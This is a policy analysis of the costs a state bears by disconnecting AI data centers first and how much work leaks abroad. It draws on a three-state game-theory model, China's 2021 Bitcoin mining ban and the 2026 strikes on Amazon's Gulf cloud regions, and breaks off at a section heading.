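# First-mover costs and workload migration when one host state acts against AI facilities

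## Why a host state might fear acting first

First-mover costs are the losses a country bears when it acts against AI data centers on its own soil before other countries do. A government that wants to stop a dangerous use of AI can start with these data centers, because they are large buildings that need land, permits and a great deal of electricity. It can cut the power to one even if a foreign company owns everything inside. But if the operator moves the work to a data center in another country, the government bears the losses from the closure and still faces much of the danger. A government that foresees this may decide not to act.

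Governments have worried for decades that if they act first on climate or tax policy, business will move to other states. Whether that fear is justified for AI depends on how much of the work would move and on what other governments do next.

### What a government can cut, and what can leave

An AI facility is a data center whose chips train or run AI models. Each job on those chips is a workload. Training is the long computation that produces a model. Its result is a file of weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The *Glossary* of NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, defines weights as "numerical parameters" that help determine the model's output. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers or actions.

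Anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) stresses that the new holder can run and alter the model on local machines without depending on the original provider. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no one can take back all existing copies of a model once its weights are public.

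The host state is the country or other jurisdiction where a facility stands. The home state is where the company that operates the facility, or makes its chips, is based. The two are often different countries. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, counted the positions that countries hold in the AI supply chain and found nine linked to companies headquartered in Switzerland, but only one on Swiss territory. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, with one position through its companies and four on its territory. They add that neither kind of link is enough to establish government control.

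Disconnection means a government cutting off a working facility's power, network or permission to operate. Refusing a permit for an unbuilt facility is a milder step with different losses. Host states tend to have the law on their side. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that foreign operators work under local rules, and that governments may have powers to make them disclose data or alter operations. Whether a legal claim gives a state actual control is less certain. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centers outside the United States, says this depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. Disconnection probably needs less cooperation than most orders, since the electricity usually comes from outside the site. That is less true of sites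 with their own power plants, which US developers in particular are now building.

A host state that disconnects an AI facility may lose machines, workloads, customers or investment. Machines can leave by truck. Brookings notes that standalone chips such as Nvidia's H100 are portable enough to smuggle, while Cerebras's WSE-3 is much harder to steal. Workloads can move over a network if the model weights and some free chips are already available at the destination. Customers can switch to a rival supplier even if the old operator moves nothing. Investment in future data centers can go elsewhere before anyone disconnects a server.

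The leakage rate is the increase in an activity elsewhere divided by the reduction in the state that acted. Economists use the same measure for carbon emissions. If a host state cuts 50 units of some operation and 30 reappear abroad, the leakage rate is 60%. A state that accepts the displaced work is a haven state. It can become one without intending to if it has spare chips and no rule against the operation.

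### Where the computing stands

The most widely used figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI. It estimated that, as of May 2025, the United States contained about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance (GPUs are the chips that do most AI work) and China 15%. Germany, Japan and France, which are strong in older kinds of supercomputing, had marginal shares. Epoch AI also estimated that its dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's total as of March 2025. The Chinese figures are the least certain. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used Epoch AI's data, treat them as a lower bound because so little about the country's computing is public.

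In October 2026 Epoch AI took a different approach, using customs records to track chips. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. A Taiwanese news report on the same work, 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, gives a US share of 78% for the first half of 2026. It also gives China 18% when counting chips rather than performance, since China relies more on less powerful chips. The drop from the earlier estimate of 15% to 10% need not mean that China fell back, because the earlier estimate adds up known machines and Epoch AI's adds up deliveries over several years. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a range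 of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

That leaves about 18% for all other countries combined, spread widely among them. Gomes cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found public cloud regions (groups of data centers from which a company rents out computing) in 39 countries, 30 of which had regions offering GPUs. The United States and China had 49 GPU regions between them, and the rest of the world had 52. GPU regions are therefore spread much more evenly than computing power. Very large sites also account for a smaller share of computing power than their fame suggests. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that the 60-odd biggest, some still under construction in July 2026, amounted to roughly 27% of deployed compute. Three of the top 60 were in China.

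Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A workload that one host state cuts off may therefore belong to a company with chips in many other countries. Most countries are also customers far more than they are hosts. According to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026), people in nearly 150 countries use AI on infrastructure that two countries largely control.

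A country's share of the world's AI computing power matters a lot to a government thinking of acting first. If the United States closed most of its facilities, the rest of the world would not have the chips to absorb the work. It would have enough to absorb the work of a country with 1% of the total. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the installed total is growing at that pace, the world adds 1% in about four days. Buyers are already waiting for those new chips, so this comparison of sizes does not predict how soon a displaced workload would find room.

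### What the first state stands to lose

The loss that residents notice is the loss of service. Firms, hospitals and ministries that depend on a local facility lose its service on the day of disconnection unless another provider serves them from elsewhere. The harm depends on the workload. Inference is sensitive to delay, so operators have reason to place it near its users, and cutting it off affects people nearby. Brookings notes that training runs are far less tied to a location. Disconnecting a training cluster may directly deprive the host state's own residents of almost nothing.

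Acting first could also cost the host state money. A working facility pays tax and buys power, though it employs few people for its size. The larger loss is probably future investment. Some governments are competing for data centers with cheap energy, fast permits and heavy subsidies, and an investor who has seen a state disconnect one facility will want better terms to risk building there.

The government could also face legal claims. The operator may hold a permit, a land lease and a long power contract, and its foreign owners may have protection under an investment treaty. What the government would owe depends on the wording of those documents and on whether it can plead an emergency, so it may have to act without knowing the amount.

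The damage from retaliation is even harder to estimate. The home state may treat the disconnection as an attack on one of its companies, and it may have something to withhold. The United States, for example, already uses export controls to influence which countries get the most advanced chips. Brookings raises the opposite concern, that host states could gain leverage over American decisions because relocating the facilities would be so expensive. A host state whose facility is hard to replace has more bargaining power and less leakage to fear, but its own users wait longer for a substitute.

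Finally, a host state might fear losing strategic position. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead. A government that accepts this will believe that it falls further behind with every month of closure. The growth rate gives this belief some support. If the world total grows to 2.5 times its size in a year, a state that held a tenth of it and added nothing would end the year with 4%. This is also the only loss that shrinks if other states follow, because it depends on relative standing.

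### Buying the service back

AI chips work just as well when used remotely. Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing policy, noted in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that companies targeted by export controls can leave the chips in a country such as Malaysia and access them from elsewhere. Users in a country that has closed its own AI facilities can likewise send their requests abroad and pay for the service, without evading any controls.

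Workload migration lowers the acting state's loss because most of the lost service comes back, perhaps slower or at a higher price. The tax revenue, the investment and the power to shut the workload down stay abroad. Migration also lowers the safety gain, because demand from the acting state keeps the dangerous workload running in a haven state. Gomes argues that the result can be worse than the starting point. When governments restrict access and offer no supervised alternative, activity moves from places where somebody can partly audit it to places where hardly anyone can. His subject is restrictions on open-weight models, and much of his evidence comes from export controls, such as a US case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. That is good evidence that people evade restrictions, but it does not give a leakage rate because it leaves out everyone who stopped.

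Physical constraints also limit how much can come back this way. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues that computing cannot move freely because it needs power, cooling, short delays and reliability. Still, a government should be suspicious if a disconnection does little economic damage, because residents may still be buying the same service from a neighbouring state. The government could ban those purchases to reduce leakage, but that would raise its own costs, and it would have trouble enforcing the ban wherever open-weight models run on office computers.

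### An illustration with three states

The numbers in this example are invented. They serve only to show how the pieces fit together.

States A, B and C host 50, 30 and 20 units of a dangerous operation. Each unit does 1 point of harm to every state, wherever it runs, so each state suffers 100 points of harm at the start. A state that acts closes every unit on its territory and loses 30 points by doing so. Sixty percent of the units it closes move to the states that are still open, in proportion to the number of units each hosts. The states decide in the order A, B, C, and each sees what the earlier ones did.

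| | Units in A | Units in B | Units in C | Total | Removed by this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 | |
| A acts | 0 | 48 | 32 | 80 | 20 |
| B acts | 0 | 0 | 60.8 | 60.8 | 19.2 |
| C acts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60.8 |

When A acts, 30 of its 50 units move, 18 to B and 12 to C, and the other 20 are gone for good. A loses 30 points by acting and gains 20 from the reduction, so it is 10 points worse off if nothing else happens. This is the simplest reason to fear acting first. When B follows, it closes 48 units, and 28.8 of them move to C. Most of the benefit comes when C closes its 60.8 units, because they have nowhere to go.

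Whether A should fear acting first depends on what it expects the other states to do. A can work that out by backward induction, starting with the last state's choice and reasoning back to the first. If A and B have acted, C would lose 30 points by acting too but avoid 60.8 points of harm. That would leave it 30.8 points ahead, so it would act.

B knows this, so it acts. If B acts, C will too, which removes the remaining 80 points at a loss to B of 30, for a net gain of 50. If B held back, C would too, because closing its 32 units while B stayed open would remove only 12.8.

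A anticipates what B and C will do, and compares a world without the operation, worth 100 − 30 = 70 points to it, with a world in which no state acts. B would not start on its own, because it would remove 12 points of harm at a cost of 30 and C would not follow. A therefore acts, and leakage of 60% does not deter it, provided it expects the others to follow.

Real governments would not be so sure. Call the follow probability p: A's estimate of the chance that both of the others will act after it does. With probability p, A gains 70, and otherwise it loses 10. Acting is worthwhile when

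70p − 10(1 − p) > 0, which means p > 12.5%.

One chance in eight is a low bar because A risks only 10 points to win 70. The calculation assumes that nobody else acts unless A does. If B and C might act anyway, the relevant figure is how much A's example raises the chance that they will.

A would gain even from partial success. If B followed but C did not, 39.2 units would be gone and A would be 9.2 points ahead. But B would be worse off, having given up 30 points to remove 19.2 units, so A could hardly count on this outcome.

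The threshold rises to 30% if the operation does its full 100 points of harm to every state until its last unit is gone, as a network of copies that can regrow from any survivor would. Acting alone, A then removes no harm and loses 30 points, so the condition becomes 70p − 30(1 − p) > 0.

Both results come from one formula. If c is the cost of acting, H the total harm and s the harm that A removes by acting alone, A should act when p is greater than (c − s)/(H − s). It makes the effect of leakage easy to trace:

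| Leakage rate | Harm A removes alone | A's result if nobody follows | Follow probability A needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30 | 0 | 0% |
| 60% | 20 | −10 | 12.5% |
| 80% | 10 | −20 | 22.2% |
| 100% | 0 | −30 | 30% |

If the rate is below 40%, A would act without waiting for anyone. At 100%, acting alone achieves nothing, just as when the harm persists to the last unit.

Size works through the same formula. Give one state 72 units, in line with the US share of AI compute since 2022, and it removes 28.8 points alone at a cost of 30. It needs a follow probability of under 2%. Even that overstates its problem, because 43 units would have to fit into countries that host 28, and leakage on that scale could hardly happen quickly. (Its costs might well be higher than 30 too.)

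If the costs for a state with a single unit shrink in proportion to A's, it loses 0.6 to remove 0.4, and almost any chance of prompting the rest to follow would justify that. But no one may notice that a small host has disconnected. Its main question is whether disconnecting would change a larger government's mind.

### When the last state would rather keep the business

So far C has gained nothing from the units that moved there. That is unrealistic, since a haven state collects tax, fees and influence from the work it accepts. By the time its turn comes, C has gained 40.8 units. Suppose each earns it r points. Acting brings C the same 30.8 as before but throws away 40.8r, so C holds out when

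r > 30.8 / 40.8, or about 0.75.

C loses 30 points by closing its 20 original units, or 1.5 a unit, which is twice the 0.75 figure. If the new units are worth anything close to 1.5 each to C, it holds out comfortably. The favourable result in the last section assumed that C's loss from acting stayed at 30 points however much business had arrived in the meantime, and a sceptic should question that assumption first.

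A single holdout at the end of the chain is enough to stop the other states from acting. If B expects C to stay open, B would lose 30 to remove 19.2, so it holds back. A then expects to act alone and holds back too, even though its own costs haven't changed.

If the full harm persists until the last unit is gone, however, C gains more by acting too. It would remove all 100 points of harm, for a net gain of 70 after the cost of acting, and would hold out only if each new unit earned it more than about 1.7 points. At 1.5 points a unit, C would give up the business, whereas it would keep it if harm fell unit by unit. Harm that persists to the last unit therefore makes acting first a worse gamble for A but makes C more likely to cooperate, and it isn't obvious in general which effect is larger.

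A and B could also pay C to close. At 1.5 a unit, with harm falling unit by unit, C is 30.4 points better off holding out. A and B would each gain 60.8 points from C's closure, so together they could compensate C and keep most of their gain.

### Prisoner's dilemma, assurance game or weakest link

The three-state example is what game theorists call an assurance game, at least while displaced units earn nothing. No state gains by acting alone. A ends 10 points down, and B and C would end 18 and 22 down. But once any two states have acted, the third gains by acting too. The game has two stable outcomes, one in which every state acts and one in which none does, and which one occurs depends on whether each government believes the others will act. Arguments about acting first often assume a prisoner's dilemma instead, in which each state does better by holding back whatever the others do, although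 all would be better off if all acted.

Income from displaced work turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma for one state at a time. If the other two states have already acted, C starts to hold out when that income reaches about 0.75 points a unit, B when it exceeds 1, and A when it exceeds roughly 1.7. All three lose the same 30 points by acting, but a state that started with fewer units gets less relief from closing them, so the smallest holds out first. Between 0.75 and 1, only C has a prisoner's-dilemma incentive, but it can stop the other two from acting.

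This difference determines which remedy will work. In an assurance game, a government needs good reason to believe the others will act, and it can rely on a promise of the form "we will if you will" because keeping it is in everyone's interest. Where a government does better by holding out, the same promise gives little assurance, and somebody has to change the payoffs with money or penalties.

A weakest-link public good is a different sort of category because it is defined by how contributions combine and leaves open what each state wants. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what each member of a community provides. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) set out other rules, including the weakest-link rule, under which everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides. For example, if a sea wall has many owners, the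 lowest stretch determines how well all of them are protected. In his 1985 correction to the paper, Hirshleifer wrote the rule as X = min xᵢ, where X is the amount available to all and xᵢ is what member i contributes. He noted that in linear situations each member has a veto over the total.

This rule fits the version of the example in which harm persists until the last unit is closed. There, xᵢ is 1 if state i has closed everything and 0 if it has not, so X is 1 only when all three states have acted. If harm instead falls as each unit closes, the states' contributions come closer to simply adding up, though leakage offsets part of each. Which version suits a real AI operation depends on what is dangerous about it. The additive version suits a service that does damage in proportion to its use. If one surviving copy of the weights can restart the whole operation, the problem is a weakest-link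 one, and after open publication the links include anyone with a copy and a suitable machine.

People seem to handle weakest-link problems rather well, at least in the laboratory. In these problems the smallest contribution sets the result for everyone (X = min xᵢ), so a player who shirks is also worse off. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had players contribute in sequence. Theory predicted the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule, where only the largest contribution counts, and the experiments strongly confirmed it. Host states face a different incentive, because a haven state gains the business that the others give up, and the weakest-link formula includes no such reward for holding back.

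The 30% threshold is also harder to meet when more states are involved, because it refers to the chance that all the others follow. With two others deciding independently, each must be about 55% likely to act. If a weakest-link problem ran through the 30 countries that had GPU cloud regions in the 2024 count, and the first mover faced the same payoffs as A, each of the other 29 would have to be about 96% likely to act. Assuming independence is pessimistic, since governments watch one another and an early follower or two would presumably bring in more. Still, a first mover could think each of the other governments very likely to act and have good reason to wait.

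## China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining

China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021 without waiting for other countries to do the same. A Bitcoin mine is a data center full of specialised computers, and China had more of these mines than any other country. The ban is the closest real example of a leading host state closing a data center industry.

In Bitcoin mining, computers race to guess the answer to a puzzle. The winner adds the next batch of transactions to Bitcoin's public ledger and receives new coins. The hash rate is the number of guesses the whole network makes each second, so it measures the network's total computing power.

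### Four weeks of shutdowns

Nearly 90% of China's mining took place in four provinces with plentiful energy: Xinjiang, Sichuan, Yunnan and Inner Mongolia. *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026) traces how the orders spread. In February 2021 Inner Mongolia published draft rules against new mines but not existing ones. On 21 May a committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, announced a crackdown on Bitcoin mining and trading. Inner Mongolia followed with eight measures on 25 May. Xinjiang ordered mines at industrial plants to close on 9 June, and Yunnan said on 12 June that it would cut off miners' electricity.

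Sichuan held out longest, and some miners had hoped for leniency there because of its surplus hydropower. On 18 June the province ordered power companies to stop supplying miners by that Sunday, DW reported. According to Fortune (2021), more than 70% of mining capacity went offline in one week of June.

The national rules followed in September, when the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning agency) and ten other bodies banned new mines and ordered a phase-out of existing ones. They also barred power companies from supplying any mine, as China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021) summarises.

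### How much of the mining came back

China's share of the Bitcoin network was falling before any national ban. The standard figures come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*, reported a drop from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021. Some companies were already building abroad. BIT Mining told Bloomberg that it had chosen sites in the United States and Kazakhstan before the policy came out.

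| Share of global hash rate | Sept 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46% | 0% (reported) | 21.11% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.84% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.22% |

The global hash rate fell 38% in June 2021, according to *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021). That roughly matched China's share just before the ban, which suggests that Chinese miners switched off at about the same time. In the daily figures from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), the lowest reading was 57.47 exahashes per second (EH/s) on 27 June, an exahash being a billion billion guesses. The rate was almost back to its pre-ban level by 21 December, at 193.64 EH/s, and reached a record 248.11 EH/s in February 2022. Daily readings fluctuate widely, but the recovery clearly took about six months.

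These numbers give a rough leakage rate if we set the network before the ban at 100 and assume the whole fall of 38 was in China. Rauchs reports a 20% "bounceback" over July and August. If that means 20% above the reduced level, the total rose from 62 to about 74.4. About 12.4 of the 38 lost units had then reappeared, a leakage rate of about 33%. Once the total is back at 100, the rate is 100%, because other countries must have gained whatever China was still missing.

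By February 2022 the same crude calculation gives leakage of far more than 100%, which displacement alone cannot explain. Mining was growing anyway, and the calculation counts that growth as leakage. The US hash rate, for example, had already risen from 15.74 to 26.18 EH/s between January and June 2021.

George and colleagues remove much of this ordinary growth by using electricity data. They compare how consumption changed in mining provinces and in other Chinese provinces, then do the same for US states, so that trends common to a whole country drop out. Over roughly two years, monthly consumption fell by 1,692 gigawatt-hours in each of the four Chinese mining provinces and rose by 419 in each of five US mining states:

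(5 × 419) / (4 × 1,692) = 31%

The equivalent figure for electricity from fossil fuels is 37%. The result depends somewhat on the method. Analysing each country separately gives a fall of 4,679 gigawatt-hours in China and a rise of 2,078 gigawatt-hours in the United States, which would make the rate 44%. All these figures exclude any mining that moved to Kazakhstan, Russia or elsewhere.

| Period | What is measured | Leakage rate |
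|---|---|---|
| To the end of August 2021 | Hash rate, whole world | about 33% |
| To late December 2021 | Hash rate, whole world | about 100% |
| To July 2023 | Electricity, China and US only | 31% (44% from the separate estimates) |

One likely reason for the gap between the last two rows is that newer machines make more guesses with the same electricity, so computing power can return in full while power consumption does not. The electricity figure is more useful to a government worried about carbon. The hash rate is the better guide for a government worried about what the computers are doing, even though it overstates the effect of the ban.

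There is also a theoretical reason to expect almost full leakage in the long run. Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues (2024), in *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans*, point out that the network issues the same number of new coins however many machines compete for them. If 38 of 100 equal machines switch off, each of the other 62 soon earns, on average, about 1.6 times as many coins. Miners then add machines until mining is no more profitable than before. The argument depends on Bitcoin's price holding up, and the price recovered from below $33,000 in June to around $50,000 by early September.

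AI services have no such fixed prize. When capacity disappears, prices rise and some customers go without. Bitcoin is therefore close to a worst case for leakage, and a government should hesitate to apply the 100% figure to AI.

### What moved, and how well anyone can tell

Investment in new mining machines moved abroad along with existing machines. George and colleagues find that China's exports of mining equipment to the main mining countries rose 30% relative to similar products, mostly because of sales to the United States. US imports of mining machines, including those from countries other than China, grew 58% relative to similar goods. They conclude that American demand had increased, and that Chinese miners selling idle machines cannot explain the whole rise. Much of the "migration" was probably new machines going to Texas or Georgia instead of Xinjiang.

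Miners also considered factors other than the price of power. Russia has plenty of energy and borders China, yet its hash rate fell from 13.56 to 8.74 EH/s between August 2021 and January 2022. The Cambridge researchers suggest political risk as one reason, since Russia's central bank was lobbying to outlaw mining.

The country figures are much less certain than the global total. They come from four mining pools, which are groups of miners who combine their computing power and share the rewards. The pools covered about 37% of the network and located their members by internet address, which a miner can disguise. In January 2022 the data showed 3.06% of world mining in Germany and 1.97% in Ireland, but the researchers knew of no meaningful mining in either country.

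China's reported zero is wrong for the same reason. Its reported hash rate rose from zero in August 2021 to 30.47 EH/s in September, and nobody could have built hidden sites on that scale in a month. The researchers think many miners kept working all summer behind foreign addresses, then grew confident enough to use local ones. If some of the July and August recovery was Chinese mining restarting in secret, the 33% leakage rate is too high. The sudden drop in the global total is firmer evidence that most mines closed, because it does not depend on where miners said they were.

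Electricity data also point to hidden mining. George and colleagues find clear falls in consumption in three of the four provinces but no clear fall in Sichuan, where the many small dams may have let miners draw power without regulators noticing.

Cambridge's country figures end in January 2022, and the best later ones come from Luxor, a company that sells services to miners. Luxor's latest estimate, in Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026), gives China 12.2% of world hashrate, or about 115 EH/s, behind only the United States and Russia. That is down from 14.1%, or about 145 EH/s, in late 2025, according to Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025). Philpot attributes China's decline to enforcement in Xinjiang, though low Bitcoin prices were pushing miners out of business nearly everywhere.

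Before the ban, China's 46% share of the network amounted to roughly 90 EH/s at most. Five years after the ban ended its dominance, China has a far smaller share but probably more mining power than it did before, and its machines are more efficient.

### Kazakhstan as a haven state

Kazakhstan had wanted Bitcoin miners' business. *Kazakhstan welcomed the Bitcoin miners that China banned* (McGregor, 2021) reports that the country had cheap coal power and had been investing in mining since 2019, and that a government report forecast $1.5 billion in taxes over five years. In August 2021 Kazakhstan ranked second to the United States in the Cambridge data, and its hash rate peaked at 27.31 EH/s that October.

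By then Kazakhstan's grid was under strain. Electricity demand, which normally grew by 1–2% a year, had risen by 8%. Data Center Dynamics (2021) reported that the 50 registered mining companies used about 600 megawatts. *How cryptocurrency mining froze a Kazakh city* (bne IntelliNews) cites local estimates that all mining together used more than 1,500 megawatts, two-thirds of it unregistered.

Mining only partly explains Kazakhstan's power shortages, though the energy ministry blamed miners for most of the extra demand. The Diplomat's *Kazakhstan’s Power Shortages* (2021) notes that the grid operator estimated mining's use at no more than 1,000 megawatts, and that repairs and bad weather had taken more generating capacity than that out of service. The political economist Almas Chukin wrote that miners might have been "the straw that broke the camel's back", on top of long-standing problems.

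Kazakhstan's government began to restrict the industry within months of the influx. The journalist Almaz Kumenov reported that the energy minister proposed in the autumn to limit the whole sector to 100 megawatts. The registered companies alone were using six times that much. The grid operator started rationing power on 15 October, after three large coal plants shut down. In January 2022 the authorities cut off all power for mining until the end of the month, a local miner told Forkast. Higher taxes and raids on unregistered mines followed. Kazakhstan now has about 15 EH/s of hashrate and has dropped out of Luxor's top ten, but the government recently signed a decree offering miners tax exemptions.

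In the three-state example, a haven state kept its facilities open if the displaced work earned it enough. Kazakhstan earned very little because most of the miners were unregistered, and President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev complained in November 2021 that "we practically do not see financial returns". Kazakhstan turned against the miners because of its own power shortage, without any agreement with China. This did not complete China's ban, because miners could move again. McGregor reports that some were already leaving for Russia and the United States.

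An AI facility could strain a small grid as much as Bitcoin mining does. But it is harder to hide than a Bitcoin mine and usually has a large, identifiable owner, so the host state can collect taxes and charge for new power lines. A country that took in relocated AI facilities would probably keep accepting them for longer than Kazakhstan accepted miners.

### What China wanted, and what it gave up

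In May 2021 the Chinese government justified the ban mainly by citing financial risk. In its September notice it focused on energy, saying that mining used a lot of electricity, produced high carbon emissions and contributed little to the economy, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). It also asked officials to distinguish mining from cloud computing and big data. An article on the Chinese news site Huanqiu added that the electricity should go to industry, to protect production and jobs.

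China's losses appear to have been modest. It gave up its lead in mining, some local tax and a large customer for electricity, while the mine owners bore the cost of moving or selling up. Electricity data give some support to the government's claim that the industry was worthless, though it had an interest in saying so after the ban. The four provinces sold about 14% more power on average to the rest of China after the ban, but new dams account for part of the increase. China also kept the factories that make mining machines, which gained export orders.

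Relocation did little to undermine most of China's stated aims. If miners leave for Texas, China no longer has the financial risk at home and its grid has more power to spare. George and colleagues estimate that its national emissions also fall by about 0.35%. In the earlier model, a state needs no confidence that others will follow if the harm removed by its own closures outweighs its losses from them. China seems to have been in that position.

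Only the global climate benefit depended on where the miners went. A study by Alex de Vries and colleagues, described in Fortune (2022), found that each kilowatt-hour used for mining produced 17% more carbon in August 2021 than it did on average in 2020. This was partly because Kazakhstan's coal plants were dirtier than China's. In the United States, George and colleagues found that old coal plants in mining states ran 1.8 hours longer per day. They still estimate that fossil generation fell across China and the United States combined, because it rose much less in the United States than it fell in China.

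The ban provides little evidence about whether the prospect of relocation deters governments, because China had mostly domestic reasons to act and could achieve its aims even if every machine reappeared abroad. A host state that closed a facility because its AI could harm people in any country would achieve much less if the AI moved abroad.

### Mining machines and AI clusters

A typical mining machine in 2021, such as Bitmain's Antminer S19 Pro, weighed around 15 kilograms, drew about 3.3 kilowatts and cooled itself with built-in fans. One person could carry it to a truck. Many miners already moved their machines from Xinjiang to Sichuan every year for the rainy season, when hydropower was cheap. Rauchs found that this migration raised Sichuan's share of Chinese mining from 14.9% to 61.1% in 2020.

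AI hardware is much harder to move. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 AI chips introduced in 2024, weighs more than a tonne and draws about 120 kilowatts, as much as 36 of those mining machines. It needs liquid cooling, so the new building must have pipes and pumps as well as a large power supply. Older, air-cooled AI servers are easier to move. Because a modern rack costs millions of dollars and loses value quickly, its owner has a strong reason to get it running elsewhere despite the difficulty.

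Bitcoin mining and AI workloads differ even more in their networking needs. Each mining machine works alone and exchanges small messages with its pool, so a mine can be split among ten sites with little loss. In a large training run, thousands of chips continually exchange results over very fast links, and they generally need to be close together. An operator that moved the chips would have to rebuild and test that network before training could resume. Inference usually needs far fewer chips working together, so it would be easier to divide among several sites.

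Mining also has no local users. A guess is worth the same to the pool whether it comes from Sichuan or Texas, apart from a small penalty for slow connections, and a mine can switch off for an afternoon without breaking any commitments. AI data centers have contracted customers and higher uptime requirements, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Last Cheap Watt* (2026), and some inference has to run near its users.

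AI machines are less mobile than mining machines in all these respects, but AI operators can move a workload without moving the machines, as Amazon's Gulf customers had to in 2026. George and colleagues similarly note that cloud companies can shift computing between facilities worldwide.

AI chips are also more flexible because they can switch to other work in the same building. A Bitcoin machine can do almost nothing except mine Bitcoin and a few similar currencies, so China's ban left owners to move, sell or hide their machines. When Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, stopped using mining in September 2022, many of its miners switched their general-purpose graphics chips to other currencies. George and colleagues estimate that this offset about 30% of the electricity saving. Banning one dangerous use of AI may therefore cost a host state less than China's ban did, because the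 facility can keep earning. But the state would have to check what the chips are doing, whereas China could simply look for mining machines.

Finally, a displaced AI operator would have a harder time finding space than the miners did. In 2021 miners could look for cheap power wherever a grid had some to spare, and the network still took half a year to recover. AI companies now compete for the same sites. Philpot reports that listed mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and other high-performance computing. Converting mining sites under these contracts adds space for AI machines, but customers have already reserved it.

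## The loss of Amazon's cloud regions in the Gulf in 2026

In March 2026 Iranian drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud provider. A strike also landed close enough to a third AWS data center, in Bahrain, to damage it. Amazon's customers in the Gulf had to find new space for their workloads, which moved to other countries, apparently mostly within Amazon's own network.

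Iran struck Amazon's data centers in the Gulf days after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. Because no host state decided to shut the data centers down, the event is no evidence of whether governments fear acting first, but it is good evidence of what customers do when a country's data centers stop without warning.

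### Regions, zones and backups

AWS divides each cloud region, or group of data centers, into separate sites called availability zones. A customer that spreads its system over several zones can keep it running if a fire or power cut disables one. AWS had three zones in the UAE and three in Bahrain.

Zones protect only against local failures. For anything larger, the customer needs a copy in another region. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) notes that customers must arrange this themselves. The cheaper option is a backup, a stored copy from which the customer can rebuild after a failure. The more expensive option is replication, which keeps a constantly updated duplicate in a second region. A customer with replication can keep operating by redirecting its users to the duplicate, a process called failover.

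### From a fire to a permanent loss

Snowflake, a data company whose UAE service ran on Amazon's machines, recorded the start of the outage as 12:25 UTC on 1 March in its incident log, *AWS* (2026). That evening it expected full recovery to take several hours, but a day later it expected "a day or more". For the first 24 hours, Amazon said only that "objects" had caused sparks and fire, according to EnterpriseAM's *AWS signals its Mideast services aren’t coming back online soon*.

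The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the fire suppression systems caused water damage. Two of the three UAE zones failed together, so even systems spread across zones could go down. By 3 March Amazon was telling customers to "take action now" and move to regions elsewhere, according to Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE* (2026).

Amazon's Bahrain region at first lost one zone. *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), a log by the networking company Alkira, records trouble in a second zone on 23 March, the same day Cloudflare noted a new disruption after drone activity. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) dates the loss of the second zone, which took the whole region offline, to April.

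On 30 April Amazon estimated that restoring the two regions would take several months, and its status page still listed 31 services as disrupted (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*, 2026). This fits Ohlsen's finding in *Natural disasters and government interference* (2026) that web traffic to the UAE region stayed low in the second quarter.

On 15 September, Amazon said it could not restore data stored only in the Bahrain region or only in mec1-az2, one of the three UAE zones. It is still working on the other two UAE zones. For Bahrain, Amazon said it had "exhausted every option" for data that customers had not moved in time, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). Amazon's next update on Bahrain is due in early 2027.

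### Who got out, and how quickly

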